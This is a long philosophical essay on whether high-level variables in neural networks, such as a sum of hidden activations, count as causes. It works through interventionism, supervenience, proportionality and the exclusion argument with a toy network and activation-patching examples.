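Eronen and Brooks, in *Interventionism and Supervenience*, think both sides went wrong when they brought supervenience into interventionism. Under Woodward's revised definitions, anything that causes a change in a supervening variable M also causes a change in its base P, so interventionism will represent M and P as effects of a common cause. They point out that definition, constitution and composition can all appear this way too, although they are very different relations, and that no serious researcher would be satisfied to learn only that two covarying variables have a common cause.

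They blame the concept of supervenience, not interventionism, which allows what they call a moderate defence of the interventionist solution. The objection has less force for networks than for minds. The equation S = h1 + h2 specifies how S is related to h1 and h2, whereas the claim that mental states supervene on brain states leaves the relation unspecified. We can include the equation in a description of the network and mark it as a definition. No one would then mistake the pair and its sum for two effects of the patching code, the way h1 and h4 are two effects of x. In a language model, the alignment map defines a variable in the same way, as long as the variable is nothing more than the function of activations that the map specifies.

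### The same defence for populations of neurons

Neuroscientists also study variables that are spread over many units. Many neurons in the cortex respond to a mixture of things, so a variable that matters to a task may have no dedicated neuron. Some researchers therefore treat the joint activity of a population as a point in a high-dimensional space, and look for low-dimensional patterns of activity, called manifolds, that encode the task's variables.

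*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, defends population-level variables as causes on interventionist grounds. It argues that these variables cannot play a causal role if all computation takes place in individual neurons, but that interventionist criteria favour no level. It examines two models from the experimental literature and finds that both support claims about how the network's computation would change under interventions on its input or on the population-level variables. It then considers what to hold fixed and concludes that the neurons that realize these variables do not exclude them as causes.

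The abstract also answers the worry that high-level variables redescribe a computation without explaining it, by citing experiments precise enough to change particular properties of the computation. This argument resembles the one for S and also depends on letting the realizers change.

### Two structures that no patch can separate

Baumgartner grants that Woodward's revised theory is compatible with mental causation, and even implies that it is possible. He denies that the theory lets anyone discover mental causation by experiment. For every structure in which a supervening property is a cause, there is another in which it is idle, and both predict the same result for every possible intervention. For the toy network, with → for causation and ⇒ for supervenience, the two structures are:

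- **S is a cause:** (h1, h2) ⇒ S, (h1, h2) → output, S → output, h3 → output
- **S is idle:** (h1, h2) ⇒ S, (h1, h2) → output, h3 → output

They differ only in the arrow from S to the output. This table compares what they predict for the base (1, 2, 4):

| Manipulation | S | Output if S is a cause | Output if S is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Write 5 and 1 into h1 and h2 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
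| Write 3 and 0 into h1 and h2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Write 5 into h1 only | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Raise the sum to 6 and keep the difference between the units | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Write 100 into h4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Set S to 6 and keep h1 = 1 and h2 = 2 | 6 | Not 7 | 7 |

Only the intervention in the last row distinguishes the two structures, and nobody can carry it out. Adding more rows would not help. However researchers choose an intervention, they carry it out by writing numbers into units, and those numbers fix the same output under both structures. The same holds for a language model with billions of activations, and for a variable that passes only some of its interchange interventions.

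Gebharter and Sekatskaya attribute to Baumgartner's later work a third possibility, in which only the path through the supervening variable is causal. In the toy network, this structure has an arrow from S to the output and none from the pair. It also fits every row we can carry out, because every pair with the same sum gives the same output. Patching can refute this structure in other networks if two realizers of the same value lead to different outputs, since S could not then be the only route. So interchange interventions can rule out some structures, but never the one in which S has no effect on the output.

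### What the revised definitions assume

The evidence cannot distinguish between the two structures, but Woodward's revised definitions count S as a cause of its realizer's effect whenever an intervention on S is associated with a change in that effect. Baumgartner considers two ways to understand this rule.

The reply might be a claim about the world, that idle supervening properties do not exist. It would then need an argument, and Baumgartner says he cannot see even the beginning of one. Epiphenomenalists, who think mental properties are idle, have every reason to reject a theory of causation that rules out their view in advance. Or the reply might be a convention about how to draw causal diagrams. It would then need little defence, but it would no longer support the claim that mental properties have causal powers. We could just as well adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as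 possible, which would always make the supervening property S idle.

He also doubts that Woodward's examples justify the exception for realizers. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its two components, so it has no causal powers of its own that the components could obscure. Medical researchers likewise assume that a drug works because of its chemistry. Nonreductive physicalists, however, say that mental properties do not reduce to their realizers, and some claim that mental properties have causal powers their realizers lack. If two properties are that independent, an experimenter would normally hold one fixed while testing the other. Baumgartner claims only that nobody has shown that realizers don't confound such tests.

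This criticism helps the case for S, because S is a sum by definition, just as total cholesterol is. By Baumgartner's reasoning, the pair therefore cannot confound a test of S. But S affects the output only by virtue of what the pair does, so it has no extra causal powers. Few interpretability researchers claim that it does. A variable like "whether the first sentence entails the second" is a less clear case. If the phrase is only a label for some function of the activations, the variable is in the same position as S, but if the phrase is supposed to name a further property that this function tracks, Baumgartner's doubts remain.

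He also objects that any separate influence of a high-level variable reaches only the first physical event outside its realizer. Suppose a decision M has a realizer P in the brain, and P leads to an action through activity in the motor cortex. Under the revised definitions, M directly causes the first physical event outside P, but once experimenters hold that event fixed, changing M no longer changes the action. Similarly, a variable in the ninth layer of a language model would directly affect only the next activations, and everything later would follow from them. Eronen and Brooks reply in *Interventionism and Supervenience* that M is still a contributing cause of the action, and that Woodward explicitly denies that direct causes have any special metaphysical status. Their reply seems right, since h1 does not stop being a cause when we add another layer between it and the output.

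### Whether the two structures really differ

Woodward responds to the underdetermination by denying that there are two structures. Baumgartner quotes an interventionist maxim from the 2003 book, "no causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". No possible manipulation distinguishes the diagram in which S is a cause from the one in which it is idle, so by this maxim they represent the same causal structure. Woodward therefore regards the question of which diagram is true as ill-posed. In his 2022 paper, he still rejects the view that the realizer is a potential confounder. If it is not one, it is hard to say what the evidence is supposed to have left undecided.

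This position is coherent, but those who take it cannot cite a successful patch as evidence against the view that S is idle, because on this position that view does not differ from their own in what it implies about the network. Shapiro and Sober had hoped that experiments would show which causal powers a high-level property has, so that the dispute would no longer be left to metaphysicians. *Interventionism and Supervenience* traces much of the disagreement to a difference in attitude, since the traditional exclusion debate is about what there is in the world, while much of the interventionist literature is about how we find out.

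Baumgartner's argument also gives no reason to prefer the activations to S as causes. Overwriting h1 could not distinguish a structure in which h1 is a cause of the output from one in which h1 is a by-product of the voltages that store it and has no effect on the output. Anyone who concludes from this underdetermination that patching has found no evidence that S is a cause must therefore conclude the same about individual neurons. Most researchers would rather accept Woodward's maxim than this conclusion, but that does not show that the maxim is true.

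### Loosening the tie between S and the activations

Gebharter and Sekatskaya try to make it possible to vary the mental variable M while holding the physical variable P fixed. Under strict supervenience, this is impossible because each value of P allows only one value of M. They suggest replacing strict supervenience with *probabilistic supervenience*, which requires that every value of M be realized by some value of P, and that any two values of M differ in how probable they make at least one value of P.

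In their example, M has two values, m1 and m2, and P has four equally likely values. The probability of m1 is 75% given p1, 50% given p2, 25% given p3 and 0% given p4. The physical state still limits the mental state, since p4 rules out m1. But p2 is compatible with both mental states, so an intervention could change M from m1 to m2 while P stays at p2. If a supposed effect of M then changed, P could not have caused the change. This is the kind of experiment that the last row of the table describes, so it could also distinguish an M that has effects from one that has none.

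Gebharter and Sekatskaya motivate the proposal by comparing supervenience with causation. Philosophers from Aristotle to Descartes thought that causes necessitate their effects, but many now accept that some causes only make their effects more probable. Similarly, a physical state might only make the mental state that supervenes on it more probable. Gebharter and Sekatskaya acknowledge that the philosopher Carl Craver considered the same relation and judged it possible but poorly motivated. They also accept that the proposal can conflict with causal closure. If changing M alters a physical effect while P stays fixed, P was not sufficient for that effect. A defender of mental causation can then give up closure, or keep it and hold that mental states cause only other mental states.

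Neither option is open for a deterministic network. When the hidden units hold 1 and 2, the probability that S is 3 is exactly 1, because S is their sum. Randomness elsewhere doesn't change this. Language models often choose their next word at random, but only after the activations have fixed the probabilities. Noise in the hidden units, or rounding differences between chips, would change h1 or h2, but S would still be their sum.

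We can make S satisfy the weaker definition only by leaving out part of its realizer. Suppose we treat h1 alone as the realizer. If y is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, then h1 = 1 gives each sum from 1 to 10 a probability of 10%. We can change S from 3 to 6 without changing h1 by writing 5 into h2, and on the base input (1, 2, 4) the output rises from 7 to 10. But h2 produced this change, which seems to come from S alone only because we left h2 out of the realizer. If a researcher found that the recorded activations of a deterministic network fixed a variable only with some probability, it would be sensible to look for the activations that the recording had missed.

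## The view that the high-level variable is the better candidate for the cause

In his replies to Baumgartner, Woodward argues that the pair (h1, h2) does not count against S as a cause. The philosopher Stephen Yablo instead treats S and the pair as rival candidates for the cause. On his view, S can be the better candidate because the pair includes detail that makes no difference to the output.

### Proportionality

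Yablo's best-known example, from 1992, is a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. As The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains, Yablo claims at least that it is better to cite the red colour as the cause than the scarlet. He also makes the stronger claim that the red colour caused the pecking and the scarlet colour did not. Only the stronger claim would reverse Kim's argument by excluding the realizer as a cause.

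Both claims rest on proportionality, the requirement that a cause contain enough detail to account for its effect and no more. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this precise with the idea of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. A cause must screen off everything it is part of, and none of its own parts may screen it off. "Part" is used here in an unusual sense, in which being red is part of being scarlet because to be scarlet is to be red in a particular way.

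In this sense, S's being 6 is part of the pair's being (5, 1). On the input (5, 1, 4), the toy network's output is 10. If we replace (5, 1) with (2, 4), S is still 6 and the output is still 10, so S screens off the pair. Nothing screens off S in this way. Its being even is part of its being 6, but if S had been 4, it would still have been even and the output would have been 8. Yablo's principle therefore rules out the pair as a cause of the output, but not S.

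Yablo's principle makes candidates compete only when one is part of the other, and this restriction matters. He considers a stricter rule, "superproportionality", on which a cause must screen off every other candidate and no other candidate may screen it off. Almost nothing would pass. Supposing that any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, he estimates a 56% chance that neither of two candidates qualifies as a cause, and a 98% chance that none of five does. The estimate is crude, but the problem is clear in a deep network. Once a later layer's activations are in place, changing an earlier layer makes no difference to the output, so superproportionality would disqualify every layer except the last. Yablo's actual principle does not disqualify the earlier layers, because they are not parts of the later ones.

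### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, derive a similar result from the idea that causes make a difference to their effects. A property F makes a difference to a property G if two conditions hold:

- **Presence:** in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
- **Absence:** in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

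They illustrate the conditions with a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" is not specific enough to be the cause, because patients who take 100 mg stay ill. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because patients who take 200 mg also recover. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

The presence condition also rules out the parity of S, which Woodward's revised definition of an intervention had allowed. On the input (5, 1, 4), S is even and the output is 10, but in some similar runs S is even and the output is 8 or 12.

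List and Menzies write about minds and brains, but their conditions apply directly to the toy network. Let the relevantly similar situations be runs in which z is 4 and the hidden units hold any of the 100 possible pairs. S being 6 makes a difference to the output being 10, since the output is 10 whenever S is 6 and never otherwise. The pair being (5, 1) fails the absence condition, because six other pairs also add up to 6 and the output is still 10 with any of them.

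So S is a cause of the output and the pair is not. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion. It is the reverse of Kim's argument, in which the lower-level property excludes the higher-level one. Downwards exclusion occurs when the higher-level property makes a difference to the effect and the effect would still occur under at least some small changes of realizer. They call such a causal relation realization-insensitive.

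On List and Menzies's account, Kim's premise that a sufficient cause excludes any property that supervenes on it is false, because the pair is sufficient for the output without being its cause. They then consider a revised principle, that a property and its realizer never both make a difference to the same effect, and find that it holds in some systems but not in others. They conclude that we must check each system separately, whereas philosophers had treated exclusion as something to settle by analysing the concept of causation. If they are right, interpretability experiments bear directly on the exclusion argument, because these experiments show whether a network's output depends on the realizer.

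### When the realizer matters

A small change to the toy network reverses the result. Suppose the output unit multiplies h2 by 1.1, so the output is h1 + 1.1 × h2 + h3. On the input (5, 1, 4), the output is 10.1. If we replace (5, 1) with (2, 4), S stays at 6, but the output rises to 10.4.

This table applies List and Menzies's conditions to both versions of the network. In each case the effect is the exact output on the input (5, 1, 4).

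| Condition | Original network, output 10 | Weighted network, output 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever S is 6, the output is the same | True | False |
| Whenever S is not 6, the output is different | True | True |
| Whenever the pair is (5, 1), the output is the same | True | True |
| Whenever the pair is not (5, 1), the output is different | False | True |

In the weighted network, the pair makes the difference to the output and S does not. List and Menzies call this upwards exclusion, and Kim's argument implies it in every case. Yablo's principle gives the same result here, since S no longer screens off the pair. Under Woodward's revised definitions, S is still a cause, because some interventions on S change the output.

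The variable W = h1 + 1.1 × h2 accounts for the output exactly, but it does not rescue the high-level description, because it only relabels the pair of h1 and h2. The digit after W's decimal point is always h2, and subtracting 1.1 × h2 from W gives h1. W therefore has 100 values, one for each pair.

The verdict also depends on how finely we describe the effect. The extra weight adds at most 0.9 to the output, so if we drop the digit after the decimal point, the output is always S + z. For the effect "the output is at least 10 but less than 11", S is again the cause and the pair is too specific. Both verdicts are correct on List and Menzies's account, because they concern different effects of the same run. Interpretability researchers make this choice when they decide whether to measure a model's label or the probability it assigns to that label.

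### Conditional irrelevance

In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, Woodward calls this kind of insensitivity conditional irrelevance and presents it as the condition under which scientists may replace many lower-level variables with far fewer higher-level ones. Once interventions have fixed the higher-level values, further interventions on the lower-level variables that are consistent with those values should not change the effect. In the original toy network, if S is 6 and h3 is 4, any change to the pair that keeps S at 6 leaves the output at 10.

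This requirement is stronger than multiple realization. S has several realizers in the weighted network too, but there they lead to different outputs. Woodward's standard example of a variable that meets the requirement is the temperature of a gas. Many arrangements of molecules give the same temperature, and once the temperature is fixed, the arrangement makes almost no further difference to the pressure.

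In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward gives the condition a larger role. He says that if the realizers of a temperature had different effects on some variable, setting the temperature would be an "ambiguous" manipulation, and temperature would not count as a cause of that variable. He requires only that all or almost all realizers have the same effect. By this standard, S is not a cause of the weighted network's exact output, because no two realizers of S = 6 give the same output. But their outputs are nearly the same, and if the 100 pairs are equally likely, S accounts for 99.8% of the variance in what h1 and h2 together contribute to the output. Requiring almost all realizers to have the same effect is different from requiring all of them to have almost the same effect, and trained networks may meet one requirement without the other.

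Causal abstraction requires conditional irrelevance, but only for the differences that the high-level model describes. Suppose two pairs have the same sum, and we patch each into the same base run. The high-level model makes the same prediction both times, so if the network matches it, the choice of pair made no difference. A network that passes every interchange intervention must therefore be insensitive to the realizer, at least for the realizers that occur on real inputs. Woodward's condition is broader, because it covers interventions that write any consistent values. The pair (100, −94) also adds to 6, and the toy network would still give the right answer, but a trained network might respond unpredictably to activations so far outside its normal range.

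The converse does not hold. A network can be perfectly insensitive to the realizer and still fail the interchange test because the researcher has the wrong rule for combining S with z. Here are four networks, each tested against the hypothesis that the output is S + z, with every pair of base and source equally likely:

| The network's output | Interchange intervention accuracy | Effect of changing the realizer but not S |
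|---|---|---|
| h1 + h2 + h3 | 100% | None |
| 2 × (h1 + h2) + h3 | 1% | None |
| h1 + 1.1 × h2 + h3 | 10% | Shifts of up to 0.9 |
| h1 + 1.1 × h2 + h3, dropping the fraction | 100% | None |

The second network scores 1% even though S, and not the realizer, makes a difference to its output. A low score therefore doesn't show that the realizer matters, and we need a separate experiment to find out whether it does.

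### Resampling the realizer

The experiment is simple when we can calculate the high-level variable S. We run the network on a base input and note the value of S. We then choose at random another input that has the same value of S, copy its h1 and h2 into the base run, leave h3 alone, and compare the output with the original. Repeating this over many inputs shows how much the output depends on the realizer when S is constant.

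For instance, the base (5, 1, 4) might take its new pair from (2, 4, 9). The original network's output stays at 10, while the weighted network's moves from 10.1 to 10.4. A second experiment that changes S is also needed, because a disconnected unit would pass the first.

Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, extends this idea to a whole hypothesis about a network. Researchers replace activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and measure how much of the network's performance remains. If the hypothesis leaves out something important, performance should fall.

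Geiger and colleagues' 2023 study did not include a separate experiment that resampled realizers, but its results bear on the question. BERT scored perfectly for the entailment variable, so different pairs of words with the same relation must have led to the same answer on the examples they tested. The patched activations also encoded the identity of one of the words, so the realizers differed in a way that the network represented, but this difference did not affect the answer. Their equality network provides less informative evidence of insensitivity because they found no such encoding of individual objects there.

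These experiments compared only the network's final answers. A change of realizer could have lowered the network's confidence in the correct answer from 99% to 60% without affecting the score. The experiments therefore support the claim that the realizer is irrelevant to the answer, but they don't show whether it affects the probabilities the network assigns to possible answers.

Evidence from brains is weaker. List and Menzies discuss Caltech research in which a program read the firing rates of neurons in monkeys and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate, and List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention, not the particular firing pattern, causes the reach. But the program only read the neurons, and showing that the patterns were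 interchangeable would require replacing one with another and checking whether the monkey still reached for the same target.

### Which alternatives count

The case for downwards exclusion depends on what would have happened if the pair had not been (5, 1). Like the philosopher David Lewis, List and Menzies answer such questions by looking at the possible situations most similar to the actual one. They assume that if Sophie's target had not been crimson (the shade in their version of the story), it might have been another shade of red. Similarly, if the pair had not been (5, 1), it might have been another pair with the same sum.

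This assumption is not obviously right for the toy network. Suppose the most similar situations are those in which a single hidden unit differs by one. The alternatives to (5, 1) are then (4, 1), (6, 1), (5, 0) and (5, 2), and with z at 4 the outputs are 9, 11, 9 and 11. None of these is 10, so the pair now meets the absence condition. S does too, so both are causes and neither excludes the other. The result changed only because we changed which alternatives we treat as close.

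List and Menzies accept that similarity can vary with context. They also depart from Lewis by allowing other situations to be as similar to the actual one as it is to itself, because otherwise the presence condition would be trivially true whenever the cause and effect had both occurred. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that this departure adds a free parameter to the theory without explaining it, and develops an alternative closer to Yablo's. In an interchange experiment, the researcher can stipulate the parameter by choosing which inputs supply the activations, but a different choice could lead to a different conclusion about the same network.

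Franklin-Hall raised a related problem in 2016 for Woodward's version of proportionality, which compares variables instead of single properties. On this version, a variable is proportional to an effect if changes in its value correspond to changes in the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" is proportional to Sophie's pecking, but so is one whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan", because every change between those values starts or stops the pecking. Proportionality therefore seems unable to explain why red is a better cause to cite than scarlet.

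We can construct the same kind of variable for the toy network, with only two values, "the pair is (5, 1)" and "the pair is (1, 2)". When z is 4, switching from one value to the other always changes the output between 10 and 7. By this standard, the variable is as proportional to the output as S is, although it is defined by specific activations.

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that a variable's values must cover all the relevant possibilities and exclude one another. "Scarlet or cyan" leaves out beige and olive green, so it is not a proper competitor to "red or not red". The variable for the toy network also leaves out possibilities, 98 of the 100 pairs. If we include all 100, the pair is not quite proportional to the output, because 570 of the 9,900 possible changes from one pair to another leave the sum and the output unchanged.

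McDonald adds that the range of possibilities depends on the context. If a local factory made paint chips only in scarlet and cyan, "scarlet or cyan" would cover every possibility there, and a chip's being scarlet would be a proportional cause of the pecking. An interpretability dataset can restrict the possibilities in the same way. If every input in a dataset had y = 1, then S would be 6 only when the pair was (5, 1), and experiments on that dataset could not distinguish S from the pair. Researchers often generate inputs from templates, which can also restrict the realizers. A claim that the output is insensitive to the realizer is therefore supported only for the realizers that occurred in the inputs tested.

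The reply succeeds against Franklin-Hall's example, but it weakens downwards exclusion. If the pair can be a proportional cause in one context and S in another, S doesn't exclude the pair in every context.

### Whether a cause can be too specific

Many ordinary causal claims seem more detailed than necessary. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but eating hemlock leaves would also have killed him. If proportionality is necessary for causation, drinking the hemlock seems not to have caused his death. McDonald answers that people who say the drinking caused his death are usually comparing it with an alternative in which Socrates took no poison. Relative to that alternative, the drinking is proportional to the death.

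Her answer fits how researchers describe patching. "Writing (5, 1) into the hidden units raised the output from 7 to 10" sounds true, and the implied alternative is leaving (1, 2) in place. Someone who says that raising S from 3 to 6 had this effect is comparing the same two runs, and doesn't need to deny that the pair was a cause.

Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that if an intention excludes its neural realizer as a cause of an action, the action loses its most plausible physical cause, which threatens causal closure. They consider three responses and find none satisfactory. One could accept that closure is often false, require only a physical state that is sufficient for the effect without being its cause, or claim that mental causes are usually sensitive to their realizers after all. Menzies himself was willing to say that physical effects need not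 always have physical causes that make a difference to them.

The toy network makes the middle response look better than Bermúdez and Cahen allow. The network's definition guarantees that the hidden activations are *sufficient* for the output, whatever we decide to call a cause. It is still odd to say that the pair did not cause the output when the output unit receives h1 and h2 and never receives S. It is even odder that we would have to call each activation a cause of the output but deny that the two together were a cause. With h2 at 1 and h3 at 4, the output is 10 if and only if h1 is 5, so h1's being 5 makes a difference, and by the same reasoning so does h2's being 1.

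Woodward avoids this result. His *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014) treats exclusion differently from List and Menzies, and McDonald reads him as taking proportionality to be a guide to good causal explanation, not a requirement on causes. Both the pair and S are causes by his basic definition, because patching (5, 1) over (1, 2) changes the output. Since the pair is conditionally irrelevant given S, we can leave it out of an explanation that cites S, but it is still a cause.

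The experiments show that the output follows the high-level variable S whichever activations realize it, which is a good reason to explain the output by citing S. For interpretability, this position is more defensible than the further claim that the activations are not causes. That claim depends on which alternatives to the actual activations are considered, and the experiments do not settle that choice.

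### Variables defined by what they do

Rellihan (2024) argues in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (Synthese) that Woodward's two conditions on higher-level causes rule out another kind of high-level variable, properties defined by their causal roles. Functionalists, for example, define pain as the state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes avoidance behaviour, such as pulling one's hand away. Rellihan argues that pain defined this way fails both conditions.

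Independent fixability requires that interventions could set a model's variables to any combination of values. The positions of a wheel and one of its spokes fail this requirement, because nobody can turn the wheel and leave the spoke where it was. Pain and avoidance behaviour also fail it if a state has to cause avoidance behaviour to count as pain, since no intervention could then produce pain without the behaviour. The firing of C-fibres, the usual stand-in for pain's realizer, can be fixed independently of the behaviour, because a surgeon could cut the nerves that connect them.

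The other condition is conditional irrelevance, and Rellihan argues that pain fails it in two ways. First, humans, octopuses and cyborgs might all feel pain, but the states that realize it are not interchangeable. If a surgeon replaced the state that realizes pain in a human with the corresponding state of a cyborg, the result would probably be a seizure or nothing at all. Second, pain's full realizer includes both the firing of C-fibres and the surroundings that give the fibres their role. If someone severed the link between tissue damage and C-fibres just as the fibres were about to fire, the fibres would no longer realize pain, because tissue damage would no longer cause their firing. The hand would still pull back, so when pain is absent, whether the hand moves depends on why the pain is absent.

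Rellihan leaves open whether functionalism or interventionism is at fault. He stresses that the conditions are not too strict in general, since temperature and the colour red meet both.

S passes too, because we defined it by a formula. We can set S to 6 by writing 5 and 1 into the hidden units and, on the same run, overwrite the output unit with 0. The definition of S doesn't require the output to depend on S. A direction that distributed alignment search finds in a layer of a language model passes for the same reason. The search chooses the direction for its effect on the output, but that causal role isn't part of the variable's definition. Once the search has ended, the variable's value is a fixed function of the activations, and the variable might turn out to have no effect on the output for new inputs.

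Other descriptions of networks do define a state by its causal role. Suppose a researcher defines a model's "refusal state" as whatever internal state harmful requests produce and that makes the model refuse. No intervention could put the model in this state without a refusal, so by Woodward's standard the state could not cause refusals. The researcher can avoid the problem by measuring how far the activations extend along a particular direction and asking whether that quantity causes refusals.

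The word "represents" raises the same issue. Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopt an account on which a state represents something only if the system uses the information the state carries. On this account, "the hidden units represent the sum" is partly a claim about what the units do, whereas "the hidden units add up to 6" is not. If Rellihan is right, researchers should name the sum as the cause of the output, rather than the fact that the network represents it.

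Patching can remove a variable that is defined by what produces it. Suppose S meant "the sum that the network has computed from its first two inputs". When we patch (5, 1) into a run on (1, 2, 4), the hidden units no longer get their values from x and y. The patch would therefore remove S instead of setting it to 6, yet the output would still rise to 10. This is analogous to severing the link between tissue damage and C-fibres.

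Rellihan's argument about octopuses and cyborgs applies to claims that span several models. Within one network, the realizers of a variable are different patterns in the same units, and researchers can test whether they are interchangeable. Two language models might both have a variable for whether one word entails another, but copying activations from one into the other would usually produce nonsense, because the models learned different weights. If all of a variable's realizers must be interchangeable, experimenters can show at most that one variable is a cause in the first model and another is a cause in the second.

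## The view that the high-level variable is nothing beyond its activations

The exclusion argument requires two candidate causes, S and the pair (h1, h2). If they are really one cause, nothing is excluded. Kim himself gave this response. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* interprets him as arguing that mental states must be reducible because what we think obviously makes a difference to what we do. For the toy network, the corresponding view is that S affects the output because S having the value 3 is nothing beyond the hidden units having the values 1 and 2.

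Multiple realization seemed to block this reply, because S can be 3 when the pair is not (1, 2). The several ways around this obstacle differ in which causal powers they give S.

### Functional reduction and causal inheritance

Kim's method is functional reduction. We first define a property by its causal role, then find whatever plays that role and explain how it does so. *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) uses the standard example of pain, defined by its links to tissue damage and to behaviour such as wincing. If the firing of C-fibres plays this role in humans, a person whose C-fibres are firing in the right setting is in pain, and there is no further fact to explain.

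This makes pain a second-order property, like Block's example of dormitivity, which a sleeping pill has because it has some chemical property that causes sleep. S's being 3 is also second-order, but it is easier to reduce because its definition is arithmetical rather than causal. We can find its realizers by addition, without experiments. Block rejects functionalism about the mind, mainly because he thinks it fails for consciousness, but S has no feature that makes it similarly hard to define.

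Kim (1992) says in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that talk of "realization" already suggests that concrete reality contains only instances of physical properties, where an instance is a property's occurrence in a particular thing at a particular time. On this picture, an instance of the physical property counts, in the right setting, as an instance of the mental one.

The same paper contains Kim's principle of causal inheritance, which *Emergence Unscathed* quotes in restating his argument. Under this principle, if a physical property P realizes a mental property M on some occasion, the causal powers of that instance of M are identical with the causal powers of P. Kim thinks the only alternative is that new powers appear at the higher level as if by magic. That is not a serious alternative in the toy network, because the program calculates every output from the activations.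 So on the input (1, 2, 5), S's being 3 has the power to give an output of 8 when h3 is 5, because the pair (1, 2) has that power.

But the principle gives S too many powers. In the version of the network with two output units, o1 is h1 + h3 and o2 is h2. On the input (1, 2, 5), the pair helps make o1 equal 6, so by causal inheritance S's being 3 does too. But if the hidden units had held 0 and 3, S would still have been 3 and o1 would have been 5. An experimenter who swapped realizers would conclude that o1 depends on h1 and not on the sum. If S's being 3 *is* the pair's being (1, 2) on this run, that distinction disappears. In his 1998 book, Kim allows a weaker principle, on which an instance of a second-order property may have only a subset of its realizer's powers.

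### The subset view

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson made the subset relation central to their accounts of realization. On their view, a higher-level property has some of its realizer's causal powers and no others. We can find the powers of S's being 3 by listing what each realizer does in the two-output network when h3 is 5:

| Realizer of S = 3 | o1 | o2 | Total of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
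| (0, 3) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| (3, 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 |

All four realizers make the total 8, and they share no other effect. The power to make the total 8 therefore belongs to S's being 3, but only the pair (1, 2) has the power to make o1 equal 6.

On this view S and the pair are still distinct, because S has only some of the pair's powers. When the total comes out as 8, the network exercises one power that belongs to both. *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* defends a similar view of minds, in which mental properties confer causal powers entirely in virtue of the physical properties they supervene on, but no mental property is identical with a physical one.

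The view also implies that experiments can discover S's powers. If the output unit weights h2 by 1.1, the seven realizers of S = 6 produce seven different outputs when h3 is 4. The only power they share is to put the output in the range from 10 to 10.6, so S has less influence in that network than in the original.

Kim could object that a property with no powers of its own is not a real addition to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Eleatic Principle, that to exist is to have causal powers. S satisfies this principle and fails only a stricter one, which requires a property to have powers that nothing else has. But h1's being 1 also fails the stricter principle, because the pair's being (1, 2) already includes every power that h1 contributes.

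This comparison also shows that, contrary to the subset view, a property can have a subset of another's powers without being realized by it. Shoemaker and Wilson both noticed that a conjunction has all the powers of its parts, although we wouldn't normally say that it realizes them. The pair's being (1, 2) is the conjunction of h1's being 1 and h2's being 2, but it doesn't realize h1's being 1 in the way that C-fibres are supposed to realize pain. The example still helps with the exclusion problem, because nobody thinks that the pair stops h1 from being a cause. If S is related to the pair in the same way as h1 is, the pair shouldn't stop S from being a cause either.

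### Sum and difference as coordinates

We can show that S and h1 are on a par by redescribing the hidden layer. Let S = h1 + h2 as before, and let D = h1 − h2. On the input (1, 2, 5), S is 3 and D is −1. The original activations can be recovered from these two numbers:

h1 = (S + D) / 2 and h2 = (S − D) / 2

S and D together contain exactly the same information as h1 and h2. Substituting them into the rule for the output gives

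output = (S + D) / 2 + (S − D) / 2 + h3 = S + h3

D cancels out. This table shows what happens when we change one quantity at a time, with h3 at 5:

| Change | h1, h2 | S | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| Raise S to 5, keep D | 2, 3 | 5 | −1 | 10 |
| Raise D to 3, keep S | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Raise h1 to 3, keep h2 | 3, 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

In a model whose variables are S, D, h3 and the output, S is one of the basic variables. It doesn't supervene on D or h3, and we can change it while holding both fixed. Of S and D, the two quantities that describe the pair, only S affects the output.

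Baumgartner could reply that h1 and h2 are still in the network. Woodward's original definition of an intervention covers causes that a model omits, and an intervention on S still changes h1 or h2. But the same reasoning applies to h1. Since h1 = (S + D) / 2, it supervenes on S and D and can't change unless one of them does. It also has many realizers. For example, h1 is 1 when S is 3 and D is −1, and also when S is 6 and D is −4. S, D and h3 are sufficient for the output. If the exclusion argument shows that S is not a cause when we start from the neurons, it also shows that h1 is not a cause when we start from S and D. The network is the same in both cases, so the argument must rely on the assumption that neurons are the basic variables.

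Geiger and colleagues generalize this redescription in *Causal Abstraction*. Given a causal model, any one-to-one map from the values of its variables to the values of another set of variables produces a new causal model. To find the new functions, we translate the new values back into the old ones, apply the old functions, and translate the results forward. Geiger and colleagues prove that the new model is an exact transformation of the old one, and they regard the two as equivalent descriptions of the same causal setup.

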